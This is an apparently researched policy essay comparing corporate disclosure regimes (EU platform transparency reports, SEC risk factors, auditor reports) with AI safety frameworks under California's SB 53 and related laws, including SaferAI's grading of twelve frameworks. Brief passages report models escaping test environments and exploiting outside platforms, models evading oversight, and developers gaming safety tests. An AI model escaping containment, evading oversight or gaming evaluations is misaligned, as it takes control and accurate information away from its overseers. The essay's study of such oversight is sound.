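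Most of these reviewers are advocacy groups, though the Knight Georgetown Institute is a university research centre. Their verdicts depend partly on judgement, but their examples are easy to check against the reports, and the reviewers broadly agree with one another. The pattern is similar to that of British modern slavery statements, whose form improved more than their content.

Platforms included numbers but often chose flattering ones. X reported that users had appealed about 2% of its decisions to restrict a post's reach, and that it had reversed 1% of the appealed decisions. X concluded that the labels were about 99% accurate. That figure covers only one kind of decision and leaves out harmful posts that X never restricted.

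ECNL could challenge some claims only because platforms must also publish counts of their moderation decisions in separate transparency reports. TikTok claimed that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate, but it restored content in about 43% of the roughly 3 million cases users complained about in the first half of 2025.

These two figures can both be accurate. TikTok later reported taking 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the second half of the year. If it took about as many in the first half, a 2% error rate would mean roughly 5 million mistakes, more than enough to account for the 1.3 million restored items. But a reader needs both figures to work this out, and the risk assessment did not discuss them together.

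### What templates changed

Until recently, platforms also chose the format of their transparency reports. They grouped their decisions differently, and some explained their methods better than others, so researchers struggled to compare the reports. The European Commission therefore imposed common templates for data from July 2025 onwards, with set definitions and machine-readable files. The Commission announced the first results in March in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

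The templates require platforms to report the recall of their automated moderation as well as its accuracy:

recall = rule-breaking items that the system caught ÷ all rule-breaking items

Accuracy alone can mislead when few items break the rules. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts break them, a system that flags nothing is still 99% accurate, even though its recall is zero.

This requirement produced information that some platforms had not previously offered. For the first half of 2025, Instagram's main measure of accuracy was the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which did not count the posts it missed. For the second half, under the template, it reported a recall of 73%, and Facebook reported 52%. YouTube reported an accuracy of 99% for user content but a recall of only 0.15%. The low recall might reflect an unusual way of calculating it rather than a system that misses nearly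 everything, but it gives regulators a clear reason to ask YouTube about it.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) tested how well eight platforms had followed the new rules. It compared their reports with 630 million entries in the DSA's Transparency Database, where platforms must log each moderation decision and the reason for it. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. In principle, the two columns should match.

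| Second half of 2025 | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 million | 4.0 million |

X logged no such actions in the database but listed 20.9 million in its own report. Trujillo and colleagues gave the report one of the highest quality scores and the database entries the lowest possible score. They suspect that separate teams prepare the two. A company can therefore take one form of disclosure seriously and neglect another on the same subject.

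Other errors were more basic. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported accuracy for each country, although the templates called for it in each official EU language. YouTube also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which is implausible for a country of 18 million residents, even allowing for businesses and tourists. It entered a link to a PDF instead of the user numbers themselves, which defeats the purpose of a machine-readable file.

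Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the templates standardised the structure of the reports but not the meaning of the answers. For example, platforms disagreed about when a decision counts as automated. This was the first round, so the errors may become rarer. Common fields also made the errors much easier to find, since nobody could have run these comparisons by computer on differently organised PDFs.

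The Commission has not required a similar template for the risk assessments, so there is little evidence about how fixed fields would affect prose about risk, which is what AI developers mostly write in their frameworks.

### Information that fits a decision

Fung, Graham and Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* that a disclosure works when it becomes part of decisions people already make. People must receive the information when and where they make those decisions, in a form they can use easily. Restaurant grades are their model case, because diners see a single letter at the door.

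The revenue results from Los Angeles support this account, since diners responded to inspections only after restaurants posted their grades in their windows. But *Full Disclosure* also relied on the hospital result, so its best example of a public benefit is now in doubt.

Newer evidence from San Francisco also suggests that placement matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review website Yelp displayed the city's hygiene scores, users' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, and by a further 9% when Yelp added a warning to the worst ones. In Britain, companies likewise cut emissions after the totals appeared in annual reports, even though site-level figures were already public.

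The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that too many things have to go right for disclosure to work. Lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must explain it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. People face so many disclosures that they ignore most of them, and shortening the text doesn't help much when the choice itself is complicated. Lawmakers keep adding mandates anyway, because mandates look cheap and offend few people.

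Some of the research that Ho and colleagues summarise supports this view. Report cards for American nursing homes barely affected which homes patients chose, and the effect of school grades on house prices faded as the grades proved erratic. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the Los Angeles grades as a success, though they later doubted the fall in illness.

But their argument is mainly about ordinary people, such as borrowers and patients, facing unfamiliar choices. Journalists and campaigners used the mining payments, and American factories seem to have used the emissions data to compare themselves with one another. These readers had the time, the skill and a reason to look. If the same holds for AI safety frameworks, it would matter less whether the public reads them than whether a few capable readers, such as officials and large customers, could use them in decisions they already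 have to make. None of these studies covers AI, so this is an inference.

### The case against templates

One objection is that companies will improve the number they report without fixing the underlying problem, and there is good evidence that this can happen. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards on heart surgery left patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected whom to treat. Leslie himself warned, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), that health insurers might work towards a good grade even if it measured the wrong things. Pay gap reporting is a milder case, since companies narrowed the gap without raising women's pay.

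The danger of gaming depends on how closely the reported number matches the aim of the disclosure. A mining company can hardly raise the payments it honestly reports without paying more. An AI developer could raise its score on a safety test by training the model on similar questions, so a required test result might need more protection against gaming than a payment does, though this is again an inference.

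Critics also object that forms encourage standard answers. Pinterest gave the content type as "other" in every one of its entries in the Transparency Database, and Facebook and Instagram did so in more than three-quarters of theirs. X described the content as synthetic media and the decision as fully manual in nearly all of its 218,000 entries, which is hard to believe. The tick boxes in the British modern slavery registry had a similar weakness.

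Stock answers in a form are at least easy to count. Trujillo and colleagues found them within months of the reports' publication, and they recommend that software check every file before it is published. Such a check could reject a country code in a language field, but it couldn't verify that an entry was true.

The remaining objection is that required fields reflect how the regulator saw the risk when it wrote the form. The DSA templates already fit some platforms badly. A post on Pinterest can be an image, a video or a mixture, and Snapchat says it does not generally track the language of its content. Trujillo and colleagues propose letting companies add fields under set conditions instead of forcing such cases into the existing ones.

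A regulator can also revise the form, as Los Angeles did twice within nine months, but each revision makes it harder to compare new figures with old ones. Requiring results under both the old and new methods for a year could reduce this problem. AI developers' tests for dangerous capabilities would probably need revision more often than a hygiene checklist, because a test that is difficult for one generation of models may be easy for the next.

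## Do enforcement and outside review keep disclosures informative?

Templates make bad answers easier to spot, but someone still has to object to them. Regulators, courts, auditors and customers all could, but most of them penalise a company for publishing nothing or something false, and few penalise it for being vague. The SEC's comment letters are the main exception, and they seem to make companies write more specifically, at least for a year or so. But after British regulators told auditors to describe the most important parts of each audit, the descriptions grew more generic over time.

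### Silence, falsehood and vagueness

Failure to file a disclosure is the easiest violation to police, because an official only has to check the list of covered companies against the documents received. Proving that a disclosure is false requires comparing it with the company's own records. An official who wants to prove that a disclosure is too vague has to judge what the company knew and how much of it the company could reasonably have published, and lawyers can dispute both.

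| Regime | If a company leaves something out | If it publishes something false | If it is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| US risk factors | SEC staff can ask it to add a risk | The SEC and shareholders can sue | SEC staff can object, and a judge may deny it the safe harbour |
| UK modern slavery statements, current law | A court can order it to publish a statement, but no minister has asked for this | No penalty in the Act | No penalty |
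| UK modern slavery statements, 2026 Bill | It can face a fine | A signatory must have declared the statement accurate | Depends on later regulations |

Punishing silence and falsehood but not vagueness gives companies a reason to write in general terms. If the invented company that buys 80% of its valves from Norvik writes "We depend on key suppliers", it has not stayed silent, and nobody could show that the sentence is false. If it discloses the 80% figure instead, that statement becomes false once the company moves some orders elsewhere and forgets to update the text. Heavier fines for false statements would make the vague sentence more attractive, unless vagueness also carried a penalty.

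Judging from corporate reporting, a law that fined AI developers for missing or untrue safety frameworks but accepted vague ones would give them an incentive to write vaguely.

### What a comment letter does

SEC staff review every listed company at least once every three years. If something in a filing seems missing or unclear, they send a comment letter, and the company explains itself or agrees to a change. Once the company has resolved every comment, the staff confirm that the review is over, and they publish the letters and replies no sooner than 20 business days later, according to the SEC's *Filing Review Process*. A comment letter doesn't impose a fine, but a company that ignores the letter risks more frequent reviews and, in extreme cases, an enforcement action.

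SEC comment letters also influence companies that don't receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that such companies changed their risk factor disclosures more from one year to the next if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry's leader, a close rival or many companies in the industry.

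A large change isn't necessarily an improvement, so Brown and colleagues also removed much of the wording common in the industry or the wider market and measured the company-specific text that remained. After the SEC wrote to an industry leader, other companies' next risk factors contained more of this text. Those companies were then less likely to receive SEC comments on their new risk factors.

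This is fairly good evidence that companies read the letters the SEC sends to other companies and revise their own disclosures in response. But a company could score well on this measure by rewriting a vague warning in unusual words, without adding any facts. A new danger facing the whole industry could also have prompted both the SEC's letter and the other companies' revisions.

This result seems to conflict with Cazier and colleagues' finding that companies received slightly fewer letters if their wording resembled their industry's. Both findings could be right, because a company can add its own details to the industry's usual phrases.

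Pan (2023), in *Regulatory Oversight and Reporting Quality*, tests the effect of review by studying companies that the SEC moved, by industry, from one of its review offices to another. This makes the test less dependent on what each company had written. The reassigned companies received more comment letters, their new review teams included more accountants, and the quality of their reporting improved. However, the SEC may have had its own reasons for choosing those industries. The study also concerns financial reporting in general, so it provides little evidence about written risk disclosures.

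Reviewers have limited time, and some questions can distract them from checking the accounts. Mayew (2020) found that SEC staff were more likely to miss a financial reporting error when their letter asked a company about its dealings with state sponsors of terrorism. Letters about other risk factors showed no similar effect, so reading risk disclosures doesn't generally seem to distract staff from the accounts.

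### Publishing the letters

Until 2004 the SEC did not routinely publish its comment letters, but that year it unexpectedly announced that it would release them all. Miguel Duro, Jonas Heese and Gaizka Ormazabal used the change to test whether making the letters public matters, and summarised their results on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They obtained older letters through freedom of information requests, so their data covered reviews of 10-Ks from 1998 to 2013.

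For each review, they measured how strongly the company's share price reacted to its earnings announcements in the 360 days before the review began and in the 360 days after. A stronger reaction suggests that investors found the earnings more informative. They then compared the two kinds of review:

effect of publication = change around published reviews − change around unpublished reviews

Reactions became about 10% stronger around published reviews and did not change significantly around unpublished ones. The effect was larger for companies that their institutional shareholders monitor closely and for those that received more substantive letters. After published reviews, companies also wrote longer narratives and were less likely to have to correct their accounts.

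All the unpublished letters predate the policy change and all the published ones came after it, so other changes in those years may explain part of the difference. The SEC also involved relatively more supervisors in its reviews after 2004, and Duro and colleagues can't rule out that this helped. But the text of the rules didn't change, so companies were not simply responding to a demand for new content.

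Neither this study nor the one by Brown and colleagues shows that the improvement lasts. One followed companies for 360 days after a review began, and the other looked at the next year's filing. Over a longer period, the average risk-factor section became somewhat less informative, even though SEC staff sent many letters about generic wording. The letters may still have slowed the decline.

### Lawsuits pull both ways

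Shareholder lawsuits give companies a good reason to correct a warning that has become outdated. Katten describes a recent example involving Peloton, which makes exercise bikes. Peloton warned that it might end up with too much inventory and have to sell it at a discount. Shareholders alleged that this had already happened, and in 2025 an appeals court allowed their claim to proceed.

In February 2026 another appeals court reached a similar decision about Funko, a toy company. The court reasoned that warning that something might happen implies it hasn't happened yet. Because such a warning is partly a claim about the present, the safe harbour for forecasts did not protect it. These rulings should discourage companies from repeating last year's paragraph after the facts have changed, which was the main fault in the Covid-19 disclosures.

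Some judges also reward detail. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, had warned that its newer products had lower profit margins. A judge let a claim against the company proceed because it had not disclosed how much lower they were. Two months later, another judge in the same district dismissed a case against the database company MongoDB, partly because its warnings described how demand for one named product, Atlas, could fall.

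But a precise warning can mislead in a way that a vague one can't. Katten cites an example that judges have used. If a company warns that its input prices may rise, investors learn nothing about current prices. If it warns that its main input may rise above $5, they may conclude that the price is now below $5, which could be false. The company could also disclose the current price, but then it would have another fact to keep accurate. Judges in that district have also held that fraud law doesn't require "maximum specificity".

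Most of these were early rulings on whether a case could continue, so they don't establish that the companies misled anyone. They do show that companies are often safest when they update their warnings but keep them broad. Cazier and colleagues' court data also suggest this.

The SEC has also penalised companies for describing past events as hypothetical. *Generic Risk Factors* (Dunshee, 2018) cites a $35 million enforcement action against Yahoo. It also advises companies to compare their risk factors with those of their peers, because no company wants to be an outlier when judges and regulators rely on precedent.

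The threat of such cases also varies with the SEC's priorities. Dunshee reports that the agency began 15 enforcement actions against public companies in the first half of 2018, down from 45 a year earlier.

Bloomberg Government reports that companies asking the SEC for new safe harbours said their risk sections had grown because these sections curb opportunistic lawsuits, not because shareholders find them useful. The companies had an interest in making this argument, but it fits the court data.

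### Auditors write boilerplate too

A law could require an independent expert to check each disclosure. Accounting has long used such checks, so its record can be used to test whether the experts' own reports stay informative.

For decades, an auditor's report on a company's accounts was close to a pass-or-fail verdict, in wording that hardly varied between companies. From 2013, Britain required auditors of large listed companies to also describe the main risks they had examined and what they had done about them. The United States introduced a similar rule in 2019, starting with the largest companies. British auditors call these items key audit matters, and American auditors call them critical audit matters. A typical one might explain how the auditor tested Boeing's estimates of its costs on fixed-price contracts.

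In *Extended auditor's reports* (2016), the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets Britain's auditing standards, reviewed 278 British reports from the second year of the new regime. It found that auditors had kept the first year's innovations and improved on some of them, and it welcomed a trend towards more detailed descriptions of risk.

*Back to where it started* (2024) found that the wording of British reports later got worse, with more boilerplate and more similarity to the previous year's report and to those of comparable companies. It also found that the market benefit of precise descriptions, which earlier research had identified, was smaller where the wording was more alike. The study concludes that audit firms had gradually built up standard blocks of text.

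Some repetition is legitimate, since the hardest part of a company's accounts may be the same every year. But growing similarity between companies is harder to excuse, and the regulator has noticed. The FRC (2026) now describes auditors' reports as "often filled with boilerplate language". A senior auditor at PwC, in the ICAEW's *How the audit report is evolving*, more gently calls the extended report "somewhat business as usual". (The ICAEW is a professional body for accountants.)

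This is closer to drift than anything seen in modern slavery statements, which were poor from the start. Investors may not have lost much, though, because they may never have gained much. *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared companies that adopted the new format with companies that kept the old one, and found no significant effect on how investors reacted to the reports.

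### Why American auditors avoid standing out

Auditors in the United States have been disclosing less. The average number of critical audit matters per report at the largest companies fell from 1.69 in the first year of the requirements to 1.43 in the third, according to *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022), a study by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors. The board's staff found no systematic sign that share prices responded to the new disclosures. In a survey of 53 investors, only 40% thought the descriptions were tailored to the audit, although 80% of those who had read them used them to identify risks.

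*Old Institutions, New Report* (Griffith, Rousseau and Zehms, 2023) helps explain why, drawing on accounts from 30 senior auditors at seven large firms, all of whom had helped introduce the new rule. The firms had put a lot of work into training, templates and head-office reviews, but the auditors also followed informal rules, the most important of which was "don't be an outlier". They kept their disclosures close to other auditors' in number, topic and wording, mainly because they feared that anything unusual would attract a PCAOB inspection.

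This rule led to other informal ones. Reporting no critical audit matters was taboo, so auditors tried to include at least one that would recur every year. They also showed drafts to the company early so that the final text would not surprise its managers or investors. The auditors were confident that they had met the standard but doubted that readers gained much.

Review by a regulator can therefore make a text more generic if its writers think unusual text attracts attention. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is, and interviewees may misremember their motives. But the account fits the falling numbers and resembles Dunshee's advice about risk factors.

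Auditors may also have worried about how investors would interpret a longer list of critical audit matters. CFO Dive describes a study that found auditors reported fewer of them in the second year, after evidence emerged that investors saw additional ones as a sign of business risk. If so, candid disclosure put the client at a disadvantage, much as it does in a risk factor.

American descriptions of critical audit matters still contain some information. Calabrese, Durkin and Suslava (2026), in *Changes in the Reporting of Critical Audit Matters*, found that the descriptions became fewer and shorter over four years, even after accounting for changes in the companies and auditors. But they also found that the extent of disclosure still varied with companies' size, complexity and profitability, and they take this as evidence that the text remained informative. Investors can easily look up size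 and profits elsewhere, though.

*Critical Audit Matters and SEC Filing Review* (2026) reports that companies whose auditors expressed more uncertainty were more likely to receive SEC comment letters on related issues. This suggests that the auditors were identifying real problems, though SEC staff may also have used the auditors' text to decide what to ask about.

Auditors may also improve a company's disclosures even if their own text is dull. In a PCAOB survey of 920 audit partners, about a quarter reported that the company they audited had changed its disclosures because of a critical audit matter. Most of these companies had added detail or made small changes to match the auditor's wording. However, the partners were assessing the effect of their own work, and none of the company finance staff the PCAOB interviewed reported significant changes.

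These studies examine how auditors describe their work on the accounts. They don't test whether having an auditor check a company's risk disclosures would make those disclosures more specific. The only inference they suggest for AI safety frameworks is that a law requiring an outside reviewer's report would have to guard against boilerplate in that report too.

### How Britain is changing the auditor's report

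The FRC revised its standards in 2026, partly in response to these complaints. The FRC's *Enhanced Auditor Reporting* (2026) summarises the 27 responses to its consultation on the changes. One rule required auditors to explain how far their audit could have detected irregularities, including fraud. Critics had widely blamed it for producing boilerplate. The FRC removed the rule for most audits but kept it for listed companies, because some investors found the explanations useful.

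The FRC also moved standard text about auditors' responsibilities to its website, so reports can refer to it instead of repeating it. Atkins's proposed list of baseline risks would do something similar for the 10-K.

The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 701 (Revised May 2026)* requires auditors to give their "key observations" on each key audit matter where relevant, and to publish the size of error they treated as material. If a company reports against the corporate governance code, its auditors must also describe how its internal controls affected the audit. Some respondents warned that these requirements would produce more boilerplate. In response, the FRC told auditors to make an observation only if it would matter to readers, and dropped advice that they explain why they had not relied on a company's controls.

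The revised standard applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so the first evidence of its effects is at least a year away.

### Ranking and praise

Regulators and campaigners can also grade disclosures in public to embarrass the worst companies or flatter the best. Little evidence shows whether this changes what companies write. The Los Angeles hygiene grades don't settle the question because they rated kitchens rather than documents. The closest evidence is that pressure from Climate Action 100+ is associated with less vague climate commitments, though it may not have caused them.

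The Rights Lab repeatedly graded farming companies' modern slavery statements, and the average score hardly changed. Its reviews were not experiments, though, and companies may worry less about a grade from a university than about one from a regulator or large shareholder.

A group of American investors that advises the PCAOB has tried to encourage better audit descriptions by praising good ones. *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters*, by Soyoung Ho, reports that the group chose the three most useful descriptions in annual reports for 2024, which were written by the auditors of Boeing, Rolls-Royce and the caterer Compass. The group received 20 nominations, down from 26 for the previous year's reports, and complained that American auditors were still reporting fewer matters, mostly on routine topics. Two rounds of awards are too few to judge the effect, but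 they at least give auditors examples of good work.

### Public bodies as customers

A large customer can penalize a company by buying from someone else, which most readers of its disclosures can't do. It can also ask for details in private, so the company doesn't have to reveal them to rivals or shareholders' lawyers. And it can reject a vague answer without proving in court that the answer broke a rule.

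The British government already has some of this power, since it can exclude suppliers from public contracts over modern slavery. But exclusion punishes the abuse rather than a poor statement about it. A supplier that has never looked for abuse might even seem safer than one that has looked and found some. Pinnington and colleagues' proposal to favour companies that report problems would reduce this risk.

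Most of the suppliers in Pinnington and colleagues' study wrote poor statements, so having the government as a customer has not been enough to produce good ones. But the study did not compare these suppliers with companies that had no public contracts, or follow what suppliers wrote after a buyer questioned their statements. It therefore can't show whether buyers would have more influence if they used the statements to choose between bids.

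### Separating enforcement from required detail

Many of the stricter regimes also demand more precise information, so it is hard to tell whether the enforcement or the precision helped. Britain's pay gap rule required a few simple figures under threat of fines, and New Zealand's climate law required reporting to a detailed standard under threat of prison.

The investors who advise the PCAOB think British audit reports are better than American ones, partly because they often include figures and the auditor's conclusions. American rules make it optional to report the outcome of audit work, whereas in Britain the FRC was already encouraging auditors to report their findings in 2016. The British reports may therefore be better because of what regulators asked for, rather than because British auditors had more to fear.

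Two comparisons help separate the effects of required content and outside review. The SEC enforces both parts of its cybersecurity rule, but only the incident reports have clearly given investors new information. This suggests that the required content matters even when the enforcer is the same. When the SEC began publishing its comment letters, companies' reporting improved although the content rules had not changed, which suggests that outside review matters too. Neither comparison fully isolates one cause, because attacks are more newsworthy than oversight committees, and other things changed after 2004.

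## What do AI safety frameworks say now, and how specific are they?

California's law on AI safety frameworks mostly requires developers to describe how they approach a subject, not to state particular facts about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) graded twelve frameworks written before that law took effect, and the median score was 18%. Most of the frameworks seem to have started out vague, and Google DeepMind's became vaguer in places when the company revised it. The science of measuring AI risks is immature, but that explains only some of the vagueness.

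### The ten topics in California's law

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a large developer must also follow its framework and describe in it how it "approaches" ten topics:

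1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. reducing the risks that its assessments reveal
4. reviewing those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
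7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that it carries out these processes
10. managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that evades oversight

A developer could arguably cover all ten topics without giving a name, number or date. For example, it must describe how it sets its thresholds but doesn't have to express them as figures. The sixth topic comes closest to requiring a fact, because the developer must include any criteria that trigger an update.

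The law defines the danger much more exactly. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. But a developer does not have to state what probability of such an incident it would accept.

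SB 53 does require facts in other documents.

| Document | What it must contain | Facts or approach | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | The ten topics | Approach | Anyone |
| Report on each new model | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and contact details | Facts | Anyone |
| Additions to that report by large developers | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework | Both | Anyone |
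| Summary of risks from in-house use | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months | Both | State officials |
| Incident report | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved in-house use | Facts | State officials |

Readers learn little about a model's safety from some of the most specific public disclosures, such as the languages it supports. They would learn more from incident reports, but these are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year.

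The public results of risk assessments could be more useful because they are tied to a particular model and release date, so a developer can't easily reuse last year's text. But the law requires only a summary. California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the law's opening findings, yet the law doesn't prescribe which tests to run, which measures to use, or how to present the results.

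SB 53 also requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks, which few of the older disclosure regimes do. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What California can penalise

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it:

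- fails to publish or submit a compliant document
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework
- fails to follow its own framework

Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The ban on false statements does not apply to a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

This list doesn't include vagueness. A court might decide that an almost empty framework doesn't comply, but the law gives no test for this. Stelling and colleagues note that it is also legally unclear what would count as a developer violating its own framework.

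The last penalty makes firm promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer writes, "Outside experts will test every new model", and another writes, "We may consult outside experts where appropriate". The first breaks the law if it skips a single test, while the second can hardly break its promise. American companies have a similar reason to keep their risk factors vague. This is an inference from the statute and from corporate reporting, not a finding about how AI developers have responded to SB 53.

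The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, though penalties for several violations could add up. Britain's modern slavery bill would instead tie its largest fines to a company's revenue.

Developers may redact their documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, but a developer that writes vaguely from the start has nothing to redact and so doesn't have to explain what it left out.

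### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York has passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, and Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on California's and New York's. All three laws require large developers to have a framework, though the Illinois requirement does not begin until January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate across the country.

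The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts of interest. They assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the Act. The developer must then publish a short summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

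Developers must show the auditor unredacted versions of their published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This should help expose developers that use redactions to hide problems or don't do what their frameworks promise. Illinois also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, according to the law firm Clark Hill. An audit may do less about vague frameworks, because an auditor can truthfully report that a developer kept a promise to "consider" something.

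The EU specifies in more detail what a framework must contain. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk, some of which resemble the criteria used in Stelling and colleagues' study. Officials can question a developer about a vague answer, much as a large customer can, but the public gains less from a document written for a regulator.

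American states may have asked for less because stricter bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did. California's legislature described frameworks as an established industry practice. If a law mirrors existing documents, companies can comply without improving them much.

### What California may add

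California's government now wants to go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the state published on 18 November. Under these, the state rather than companies would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

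These standards would fill a large gap. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. California has passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

On 7 December 2026 state Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year was serious enough to trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The governor's office counts dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. But under SB 53 a loss of control normally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Much of what the public knows about these cases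 therefore comes from companies' voluntary reports.

| | SB 53 | AB 1 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| What makes a developer "large" | Revenue above $500 million a year | Spending above $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Time to report if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | One hour |
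| Outside oversight | Developers describe how they use third parties | The state assigns evaluators to work inside large developers |
| Emergency powers | None | The Office of Emergency Services can issue orders |

The figure for model size comes from *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill and reports that California's Department of Justice is one of its sponsors. AB 1 would also require developers to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them in-house. These changes would depend less on what companies choose to write, because an evaluator inside the company could compare the framework with what its staff do.

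### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

Stelling and her co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed the companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 criteria, mainly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, under four headings:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could cause harm.
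- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it accepts and what results would trigger stronger safeguards.
- **Risk treatment** covers the safeguards themselves and how the company checks that they work.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them.

For each criterion, a framework could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. One criterion is whether the company has an executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. Microsoft scored 25% because it has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but did not clearly define the job. Eight companies scored 0% on this criterion.

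The researchers weighted the criteria by importance to get a score for each heading, and gave the four headings equal weight:

overall score = (identification + analysis + treatment + governance) ÷ 4

For Anthropic, this gives (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%.

| | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
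| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
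| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its peers. It would score three times the median, but still only 54%.

Companies lose points both for leaving out a topic and for writing about it vaguely, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that 18% of a framework is specific. The study also did not measure how much wording the companies shared. The standard is deliberately high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

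Some of the scores depend on the graders' judgement. At least two other researchers reviewed each score, and the team published its reasoning for all 780, but it did not report how often independent graders would agree. Three of the study's authors also helped write the 2025 paper that the criteria came from. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company that ranked third, write its framework.

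SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, but another ratings project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI looked only at the promises in the frameworks, while AI Lab Watch considers companies' wider safety work. A good framework score is therefore weak evidence that a company is safe.

SaferAI based Anthropic's score on version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version with version 3 in February 2026.

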